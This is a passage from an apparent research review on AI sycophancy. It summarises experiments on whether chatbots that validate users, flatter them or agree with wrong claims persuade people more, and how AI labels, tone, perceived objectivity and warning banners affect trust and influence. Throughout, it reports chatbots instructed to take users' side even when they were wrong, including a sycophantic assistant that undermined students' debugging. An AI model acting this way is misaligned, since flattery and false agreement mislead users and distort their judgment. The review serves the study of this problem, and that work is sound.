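In the experiment that varied the label, 801 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided against the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either supported the poster or agreed with the forum. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, but AI systems had written every reply. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising.

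Sycophantic replies raised people's sense of being right by about 43% compared with critical replies, and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 21%. The label had no significant effect on either rating, and it didn't significantly change how much sycophancy affected them. It did change what people thought of the adviser:

| Rating | Effect of a sycophantic reply | Effect of the human label |
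|---|---|---|
| Sense of being right | +1.55 | Not significant |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.04 | Not significant |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.96 | +0.67 |

The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. The AI label lowered trust but had no detectable effect on influence. The human label raised the adviser's perceived integrity more than sycophancy did, yet people who saw it were no more inclined to accept the reply's verdict.

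The 43% is the gap between approval and disapproval, so it doesn't measure how far approval alone moved people. The experiments had no neutral reply, and Cheng and colleagues note that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approving. Disapproval may therefore have caused much of the gap. This matters less for testing the label's effect, because people who think machines are objective should give more weight to both approval and disapproval from a machine. If people thought this way, the gap should have been wider when replies were labeled as AI, whichever kind of reply caused it.

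The experiment could have missed a modest difference, though. The 95% confidence interval for sycophancy's effect on people's sense of being right (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) ran from 1.21 to 1.88 points. Judging from that width, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between the labels only if sycophancy moved people about 0.7 points more under one than under the other. It would probably have detected an AI label that made sycophancy's effect 50% stronger, but could easily have missed one that made it 20% stronger.

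The result counts against the view that machines persuade by seeming neutral. But it provides little evidence on whether they persuade by seeming to have no motive, because the supposed human was also a stranger with no friendship to protect.

### Whether a machine-like manner helps

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a machine-like tone makes a reply more convincing than a warm one. All 804 participants knew they were reading an AI's reply. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend while keeping its content.

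Sycophancy had an even larger effect here, raising people's sense of being right by 2.07 points (62%) and lowering their willingness to make amends by 1.34 points (28%). The AI's tone made no significant difference to either. But sycophancy increased trust in the AI's integrity less when the AI sounded like a friend. Perhaps support from a friendly voice seems more like kindness than judgment, as the no-motive view would suggest. The difference was barely significant, though, and the friendly replies still influenced how people judged their own behaviour.

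The remaining experiment did not vary the chatbot's label or tone. In it, 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the sycophantic version, which treated their behaviour as justified, felt more in the right than the other group, by 1.03 points or 25%, and were less willing to make amends, by 0.49 points or 10%. These effects are smaller than in the imagined disputes, possibly because people already had settled opinions about their own disputes. A researcher who has worked on an idea for months may likewise be harder to persuade than someone new to it.

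An exploratory analysis suggests why the sycophantic replies persuaded readers under either label. These replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, so readers saw less evidence that they might be wrong. An omission is as hard to notice in a person's reply as in a program's, which fits the view that praise persuades because it looks like evidence.

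Other experiments suggest that people do listen more to an AI with a machine-like manner. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes four such experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less often they changed their answer to match it. In the second, participants made moral decisions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. They liked a humanlike voice agent better but listened more to a robotic one.

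The third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other. People who played against a humanlike agent became less cooperative over time, while those who played against a robotic one did not. In the fourth experiment, which simulated a self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

Georgia Tech attributes the pattern to automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. The finding is some of the best evidence for the objectivity explanation because it covers what people did, not just what they thought of the agent. Trust and influence also differed again, since people preferred one agent but followed the other.

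This evidence applies only indirectly to praise. Everyone dealt with a machine, so the experiments compared two styles of machine rather than a machine with a person. The trivia result is also a correlation, and people who disagreed with the AI's answers may have rated it as more humanlike because it seemed fallible. More importantly, following the agent could mean giving up one's own answer, whereas accepting praise means keeping an opinion one already likes. Eun-Ju Lee's experiments, described earlier, found the opposite pattern among intuitive thinkers, who followed a computer's suggestions more often when it had a human voice.

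### Labels on policy arguments and debates

Studies of ordinary persuasion put tighter limits on how much an AI label can change a message's persuasiveness. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. One group saw a label attributing the argument to an expert AI model, another saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and a third saw no label. About 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

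The arguments shifted people's support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was 1.04 points smaller under the AI label than under the human label, with a confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. The data are therefore compatible with an AI advantage of up to about 8% of the average effect or a disadvantage of up to about 30%. Results under the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.11 points. If people were persuaded largely because they believed machines are objective, the AI label should have added more than that.

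Some results suggest that messages persuade more when labeled as human. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who didn't believe their label, the human label's advantage grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older people were significantly less persuaded under the AI label than under the human one.

Both labels described the source as an expert, however, and people may see a policy expert as about as objective as an expert machine. The result might have been different if the human source had been an ordinary person or an advocate. The study also used policies that most people had no strong views on, so participants had no particular wish to believe the argument, unlike a researcher who hears that her own idea is excellent.

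Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, studied firmly held opinions. Their 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it over two rounds of conversation. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a humanlike style.

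Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded people, and that a human expert presenting the same facts would have been as persuasive. If perceived neutrality ever makes a machine more persuasive, it should do so when the machine contradicts people, because they then have the most reason to look for bias.

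The label didn't convince everyone in the "expert" group. Only 45% clearly wrote about their partner as a human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. If many of them thought they were talking to a machine, the two groups partly shared the same belief, which would hide some of any real difference. The result didn't change when the researchers removed those who suspected an AI, but this check is imperfect because people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade.

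Older research has similar findings. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human sources were equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do. Most of those experiments predate the current assistants. Live chats offer little more support for the objectivity explanation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the notice "This chatbot is AI" had no detectable effect, though participants almost certainly already knew they were talking to an AI.

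### Where the label does matter

Labels have clearer effects on how people feel about a reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment, apparently by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), on whether people feel heard. People generally found AI replies more supportive than human ones, but they felt more heard and understood when they believed a reply came from a human. When the labels were accurate, these two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

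Another experiment used only AI-written replies and labelled them at random. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants found the replies more empathetic when they were labelled as human-written. The more participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it.

This difference between feelings and beliefs makes sense, because people feel understood only if they think someone has understood them, so it matters who wrote the reply. An argument about college athletes can be sound whoever wrote it. Praise can work in both ways because it conveys both approval and a judgment of the work's quality. The researcher might therefore value the compliment more from her friend, as a sign that he believes in her, but learn as much about her experiment from the same words under a chatbot's name.

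An AI label can also make information seem less dependable. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 1,050 people rated medical advice. They considered it more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) when the label named a human author than when it named an AI. They rated advice attributed to a human working with AI no higher than advice attributed to AI alone. The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so they weren't rating AI-labeled advice lower on every measure. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) likewise found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited wider effects.

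The AI label lowered ratings of reliability and accuracy, but it should have raised them if people generally thought of machines as neutral and accurate judges. The effects were small, though, and lower ratings don't necessarily mean less influence.

### People who think the adviser is objective

One result from Cheng and colleagues favours the objectivity explanation. In their experiment with 801 people, sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who rated the adviser as more objective. With each one-unit increase in perceived objectivity, sycophancy raised people's sense of being right by a further 0.72 and reduced their willingness to make amends by a further 0.52.

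Perceived objectivity could make an adviser more persuasive even though the AI label made no difference, because the label may not have made the adviser seem more objective. Perceived objectivity varies from person to person under both labels, and people can see a stranger on the internet as an impartial outsider just as they can a machine. The main article doesn't compare the objectivity ratings under the two labels, so it's unclear whether the label made the adviser seem more objective, as intended. The label could also have had two opposite effects, making the adviser seem more impartial but less able to understand a quarrel.

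The ratings also have a weakness that random labels don't have. As in the German news study by Wischnewski and Krämer, participants gave them after reading the text, so a reply that convinced people may have made the adviser seem more objective. The following invented ratings show how this could produce the same pattern even if perceived objectivity had no influence at all:

| Reply | Reader's reaction | Adviser's objectivity | Sense of being right |
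|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Convinced | 6 | 6 |
| Sycophantic | Unconvinced | 3 | 4 |
| Critical | Convinced | 6 | 2 |
| Critical | Unconvinced | 3 | 4 |

Among readers who rated the adviser's objectivity at 6, those who got the sycophantic reply felt 4 points more in the right than those who got the critical one. Among readers who rated it at 3, there was no difference. An analyst would conclude that perceived objectivity greatly amplifies the effect of sycophancy, but in this example people judged the adviser objective only because it had already convinced them. If equal numbers of people accept each kind of reply, both advisers also get the same average objectivity rating. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), people found sycophantic and critical AIs equally objective.

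*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found a similar link in an experiment on a voting reform. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic were more susceptible to biased information from an AI, but those with more prior trust in AI were less susceptible, so the two beliefs are not interchangeable. The researchers randomly assigned the bias and the sycophantic tone, but not the beliefs. The bias had a strong effect on people's opinions and the sycophantic tone had a smaller one, which again suggests that the content mattered more than the flattery.

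### When the human seems more neutral

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, measured perceived neutrality and persuasion under AI and human labels. They expected the AI label to do better, partly because of the machine heuristic. Their 554 participants, from the United States and Britain, had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Some knowingly debated an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. Others thought they were debating a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, but Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies for both groups. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the chatbot.

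Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 under the AI label and about 13 under the human label. Participants also considered the AI less neutral than the supposed human (d = 0.52). In a statistical analysis of possible explanations, differences in perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 points of the 5.9-point gap. People who believed in the machine heuristic did find the AI more neutral and changed their minds more, but they were evidently too few to give the AI an overall advantage.

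If these results are right, people find a source more persuasive when it seems neutral, but by 2026 they no longer assume a machine is neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that bad experiences with chatbots and critical news coverage have made people more cautious since Boissin and colleagues ran their study. They also think people pay more attention to the source when the topic is their own health.

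The size of the gap is doubtful, however, because the researchers excluded 87 people who suspected that their human partner was an AI, and there was no equivalent group to exclude under the AI label. The remaining people in the human-label group, about 182, may have been unusually trusting. If the 87 had been included and none had changed their minds, the average fall would have been 8.8 points instead of 13, and most of the human advantage would have disappeared. Participants also rated neutrality after the debate, so cause and effect are unclear, as they are for the objectivity ratings in the *Science* experiment.

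### Changing how neutral a chatbot seems

One experiment randomly varied people's belief in a chatbot's neutrality, but it tested political persuasion rather than praise. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed one such view with ChatGPT, which tried to change their minds over three rounds.

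Before the conversation, two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. To strengthen the message, the researchers also showed one of these groups true information about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with a leading politician from that party. A third group read a general notice that AI systems can be biased, and a control group read nothing.

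Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale in the control group and by 0.86 points in the group that read the stronger message. The stronger message thus reduced persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the milder version reduced it by 23%. Both had significantly more effect than the general notice. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken view, 34% of the control group gave it up completely, compared with 22% of the group that read the stronger message.

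This is better evidence for the objectivity explanation than any correlation, because people were randomly assigned to read the message and read it before the conversation began. It shows that a chatbot can lose influence when people stop seeing it as neutral. But nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained, so perceived neutrality can't have been the main reason ChatGPT changed people's minds, unless many readers didn't believe the message.

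Besides casting doubt on ChatGPT's neutrality, the message linked it to the reader's political opponents, which gave readers a reason to suspect hostile intentions behind its answers. In the transcripts, people who read the stronger version wrote more and argued back more. Evidence that a chatbot flatters its users might provoke less resistance, because that bias is in the user's favour and few people argue with a compliment. But praise from a chatbot that praises everything is almost worthless as evidence, while an argument about tax cuts can be right even if its source has a political slant. People who think this through should therefore reduce the influence of praise by much more than 28%.

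No experiment described here praised people's own technical work and varied the label saying who gave the praise. Castelo and colleagues found that people rely on algorithms more for tasks that seem objective, so a machine's reputation may help especially little in moral disputes. An AI label could therefore add more weight to "your sample is large enough" than to "you were right to be angry with your sister".

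## Do people notice sycophancy, or mistake agreement for objectivity?

The objectivity explanation assumes that people first believe a chatbot is neutral and therefore accept its praise. The order could also be the reverse. A researcher who already suspects that her idea is good might conclude that the chatbot is a fair judge because it agrees with her. Its apparent objectivity would then be a result of the agreement, and couldn't explain why the praise persuaded her.

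People often judge each other this way. The psychologist Lee Ross described "naive realism", people's tendency to think they see the world as it is. According to Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist?*, a naive realist expects any reasonable person to agree with her once they know the facts, and takes continued disagreement as a sign of bias. *When disagreement gets ugly* found that people do see those who disagree with them as biased. Liking may matter too. In *Everyone I don't like is biased*, participants considered themselves much less biased than someone they knew and disliked, so a chatbot might seem fair partly because it is pleasant.

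### Chatbots that agree seem unbiased

Steve Rathje and his colleagues tested this with chatbots in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control and question another's. A third group discussed gun control with the chatbot without any such instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

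People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Both were machines instructed to lean a particular way, so if people thought a source was neutral because it was a machine, they should have rated both as unbiased. People were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the chatbot's behaviour must have caused the difference in perceived bias. The correlations between persuasion and perceived objectivity described earlier couldn't establish causation.

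People may be unusually likely to mistake agreement for objectivity in politics, where a chatbot that argues against someone's views on gun control sounds like the other party. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, some participants called sycophantic replies "objective" or "fair", but participants on average rated sycophantic and critical AIs as equally objective. Those conversations were about personal disputes, where neither answer belonged to a political side. An experiment in chemistry or psychology usually has no political side either, so a researcher might accept criticism of it without suspecting bias.

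The chatbots also changed people's opinions slightly. Iyer reports that the sycophantic version made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the disagreeable version made them 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so these results apply to a chatbot more sycophantic than the ordinary one.

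The third experiment, which had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, examined which part of sycophancy was responsible. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, and others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, the sycophantic one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one. When they gave no facts, attitude extremity did not differ between the two. Overall, one-sided facts drove extremity and certainty, and validation drove enjoyment.

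These results are some evidence against the objectivity explanation. If people considered the fact-free sycophantic chatbot unbiased, its endorsement alone should have strengthened their views. But most people have held their views on such issues for years, so a brief "you're right" may add little. A researcher with a new idea has a less settled opinion, so a bare endorsement could affect her more.

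Talking about politics with a sycophantic chatbot made people rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy, though the chatbot had no real basis for assessing either. This result, which is closer to the effect of praise, resembles Fogg and Nass's finding that people rated their own performance higher after feedback they knew was empty. It supports the view that flattery works whatever its source.

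### Favourable results seem fair

People also judge algorithms by whether the results favor them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment with 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers told them that an algorithm had examined their work history to decide whether they deserved a "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The verdict was actually random. On a seven-point scale, workers who "failed" rated the process 1.04 points less fair than those who "passed".

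Before giving the verdict, the researchers showed each worker a table of the algorithm's error rates. Half saw nearly equal rates across groups, and the other half saw large gaps, such as errors for 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men. This evidence of bias lowered fairness ratings by only about 0.4 points, less than half the effect of a personal failure. Having staff review the algorithm's decisions made no significant difference, although the objectivity explanation suggests that people would see a purely mechanical decision as more impartial.

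Judging a source by whether it agrees can be rational. Suppose the researcher is 80% sure that her idea is good and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge. Suppose also that a good judge praises 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, while a poor judge praises half of each. A good judge would praise her idea with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and a poor judge with probability 50%. Praise should therefore raise her belief that the chatbot is a good judge from 50% to 60%, and criticism should lower it to 34%.

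The calculation changes if she also considers a flatterer, which praises everything:

| Kind of assistant | Chance that it praises her idea | Her belief before and after praise, ignoring flatterers | Her belief before and after praise, including flatterers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 74% | 50% → 60% | 33% → 33% |
| Poor judge | 50% | 50% → 40% | 33% → 22% |
| Flatterer | 100% | not considered | 33% → 45% |

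With these invented numbers, once she allows for flattery, she learns almost nothing from praise about whether the chatbot is a good judge, and she has more reason to think it is a flatterer. Forgetting that possibility would be a mistake, and an easy one to make if she sees no reason for a machine to flatter her.

The experiment with Mechanical Turk workers suggests that people don't rely only on this kind of reasoning. Before the verdict, 153 of them predicted that they would fail. Failing confirmed their own assessment, so it should have made the algorithm look accurate. Yet those who passed rated it as significantly fairer than those who failed. Some may have expected to fail because they thought the algorithm would be too harsh, but the result suggests that people find a verdict fair partly because they like it.

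### People who are asked can recognise flattery

Other research suggests that people notice sycophancy easily. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-item questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is. In one study, 291 people each read a conversation about a moral or personal matter between a user, labelled "A", and a chatbot, labelled "B". The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. On a five-point scale of sycophancy, readers rated the flattering chatbot 4.09 on average and the challenging one 2.70.

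This difference (d = 2.32) is extremely large for psychology research. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 99% of people who read the sycophantic conversations gave a higher rating than the average for the other conversations. In a repeat with 295 people and different conversations, the difference was smaller but still very large (d = 1.57).

The scale has three parts. Uncritical agreement means supporting the user's view without questioning it, obsequiousness means flattering and trying to please, and excitement means enthusiasm for the conversation. Their relationships with trust differ, as shown by the correlations below, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

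| Part of the scale | Difference between the chatbots (d), first study | Correlation with trust, first study | Correlation with trust, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 2.17 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.85 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Whole scale | 2.32 | −0.08 | −0.11 |

Readers trusted a chatbot less if they thought it was trying to ingratiate itself, and more if it seemed enthusiastic. They could see very clearly that the chatbot agreed with everything, but this uncritical agreement had practically no relationship with trust. A single score for sycophancy hides the pattern because the positive and negative relationships largely cancel out.

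The correlations can't show that flattery lowers trust, since people who disliked a chatbot for other reasons may have been quicker to call it a flatterer. The large difference between the chatbots also overstates how well people would detect sycophancy in daily life, because the researchers had instructed the two chatbots to behave in opposite ways and the questionnaire asked about flattery directly. Readers were also judging flattery aimed at someone else, and Vonk's work on ingratiation suggests that observers tend to be more suspicious of a compliment than the person who receives it.

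People can also recognise agreement in their own conversations, at least when asked. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants correctly said after a political discussion whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Participants made more mistakes when it disagreed, possibly because it did so respectfully.

An early experiment found that obvious sycophancy reduced trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), 100 people answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version that always agreed with their first guess. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it afterwards. In the ordinary group, 94% used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% in the sycophantic group. Stated trust also fell in the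 sycophantic group.

Carro acknowledges that the sycophancy was highly exaggerated. Participants entered a prompt asking the chatbot to consider their beliefs, and some blamed its odd behaviour on that prompt. Carro excluded 70 of the 170 participants from the analysis because they hadn't followed the instructions or the chatbot hadn't been sycophantic.

In Carro's experiment, 16 participants in the sycophantic group never learned the correct answers but followed the chatbot on all three questions, even though 15 of them said its responses were unreliable or inaccurate. The chatbot repeated each person's guess, so following it meant giving the answer they would have given anyway. Their answers therefore don't show that the chatbot influenced them despite their distrust.

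### Compliments can give agreement away

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied agreement and compliments separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for their opinion. One version then argued for whatever view they expressed, while another kept presenting both sides. Each version either complimented participants, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or kept a neutral, professional tone.

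Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale. The questions included whether it was pretending in order to please its users, so the ratings partly measured whether people saw a motive behind its replies.

| Tone | Chatbot adopted the participant's view | Chatbot kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. A further analysis linked these differences in perceived authenticity to trust. About 26 of the roughly 56 people who talked to the complimentary, agreeing version wrote sceptical comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a man who talked to the neutral, agreeing version thought it agreed because he was making good points, not because of its programming. He mistook the chatbot's adaptation to him for an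 assessment of his argument, and the researcher could make the same mistake about her idea.

In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun concludes that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that changes of opinion in a neutral tone are much harder to detect. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The overall pattern in the table is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but judging from the published standard errors, neither row's difference would be significant on its own. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot almost as complimentary as the other one (4.81 compared with 4.97 out of 7), so compliments may not explain the difference. Ratings of authenticity also don't show directly whether people detected sycophancy. People did notice that the agreeing versions adjusted their opinions more (4.58 compared with 4.01 for the others).

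Compliments also increased trust, because they made the chatbot feel more like a social being. Participants' attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. The neutral, agreeing version had the highest share of people who kept or strengthened their original view, at 73%, compared with 57% for the neutral version that gave both sides. With about 56 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

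An assistant with more independent judgment doesn't necessarily seem more trustworthy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful. Two others were instructed to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly, and the baseline had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the baseline 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

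In the first of two studies, 200 people discussed three policies with one of these versions, such as a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the objective version lower on respect and satisfaction than all the others, and lower on trust than the baseline:

| Rating out of 5 | Objective version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 3.66 | 4.47 (strongly sycophantic) |
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 (baseline) |
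| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 (baseline) |

Making the chatbot more sycophantic didn't raise its ratings above the baseline's, perhaps because the baseline was already very agreeable. On questions with two possible answers, the baseline matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time.

Naveed and Fain called the instructions "objective", but these ratings don't show how objective participants thought the chatbot was. They also don't show whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. But if people valued an assistant mainly for its neutrality, the version closest to neutral should have received higher ratings.

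Here too, participants trusted the baseline assistant more than the objective version, but they changed their opinion ratings about as often with each (38% and 36% of discussions). Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the baseline. The objective version may therefore have been better at making people doubt themselves, although the evidence for an overall difference in how often confidence fell is borderline after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

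In the second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 among those who used the mildly sycophantic one. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly. Independent feedback thus somewhat reduced approval of the assistant in discussions and had no measurable benefit in a fairly easy writing task.

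### Noticing without being asked about flattery

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 undergraduates had a practical reason to care whether the chatbot was right. They tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with a sycophantic version. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one.

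Interviewers then asked participants, without mentioning sycophancy, whether they had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Only seven of the 24 described something related to it, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting, and 12 noticed none. Ratings of helpfulness and reliability didn't differ significantly, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

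Several students sensed that one session had gone worse but blamed themselves. One thought they had asked the sycophantic chatbot irrelevant questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked it to. By blaming themselves, they kept a good opinion of the chatbot. Yet many of the same students said they had noticed everyday chatbots being too agreeable, so they knew about the problem in general but missed it while they were working.

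Online discussions show how people do catch it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. They describe four ways in which users recognised sycophancy:

- Stock praise, such as calling a routine question "beautiful" or "phenomenal".
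- Their own knowledge. One person deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all.
- Comparison with other chatbots, search engines or books, which sometimes criticised what ChatGPT had praised.
- Contradictions, when ChatGPT changed its answer depending on how they phrased the question.

Stock praise is the only sign of sycophancy that people can see in a single reply. The other methods of detecting it require expertise, another source or a second attempt, and people are unlikely to use them unless they already have doubts. If developers remove the stock praise but leave the agreement, users lose the easiest clue. The posts can't show how often people miss sycophancy, though, because people who never noticed it wouldn't have posted about it.

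### Seeing agreement without suspecting it

Part of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from the word "sycophancy". Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use it for behaviours as different as excessive praise, agreement with false claims and failure to offer corrections. A person may recognise excessive praise immediately but not notice that a correction is missing.

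People can also notice agreement without thinking there is too much of it. Readers in the study by Rehani and colleagues clearly saw uncritical agreement, but it was unrelated to how much they trusted the chatbot. Someone who thinks she is right has no reason to find agreement suspicious, because she would expect a fair judge to agree too. She may become suspicious only when the praise exceeds her own opinion of her work, or when the chatbot agrees with something she knows is wrong.

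Agreement could also make a slant harder to spot. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) found that both liberals and conservatives were worse at telling biased from unbiased statements when the statements matched their politics. However, they did not generally rate matching statements as less biased, and liberals saw somewhat more bias in them than moderates did. The results are therefore mixed, and the study concerned written statements rather than chatbots.

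There is strong evidence that people can recognise blatant flattery when asked about it in a questionnaire, and good experimental evidence that a chatbot seems less biased to people when it agrees with them about politics. The evidence only suggests that people mistake agreement for fairness specifically when the chatbot's tone is neutral. It comes mainly from Sun and Wang's experiment, which measured authenticity rather than fairness and found a fairly weak pattern. None of these experiments varied both the tone and the amount of praise for people's own work and then measured how objective the chatbot seemed.

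Even if people see a chatbot as objective because it agrees with them, that perception could still make its praise more persuasive. If the chatbot agrees with the researcher on several small points, she may see it as impartial and give more weight to its verdict on her experiment. A study could test this by having a chatbot agree or disagree with people about one topic and then give everyone the same praise for unrelated work. If the people it agreed with find the praise more persuasive, but only to the extent that they think the chatbot is unbiased, perceived objectivity would be part of the cause.

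## Does a warning about sycophancy reduce trust or influence?

People recognise blatant flattery when asked about it, so an obvious remedy is to warn them before they talk to an assistant. Legislators are considering such warnings, especially to protect minors. Warning people also tests the rival explanations, because only some predict that influence will fall along with trust.

### Three banners above a chatbot that took people's side

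In June 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues published a trial with 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, for instance over leaving someone out or meddling in someone else's business. Each person discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable. Only the banner above the chat differed between groups. One group had no banner, and another saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third group saw a banner that warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

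The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The other two banners lowered people's opinion of the chatbot slightly. The table gives the differences from the group without a banner in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two outcomes:

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
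| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Sense of being right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The first four differences are statistically significant for both warnings, and the last two are not significant for either. Neither warning made people feel less understood or cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection, because people think less of the chatbot but remain about as open to its influence.

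All these effects are small. A difference of 0.11 means that about 54% of people who saw no warning banner rated the chatbot as more objective than the average person who saw one. If the warning had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

### How much the null result rules out

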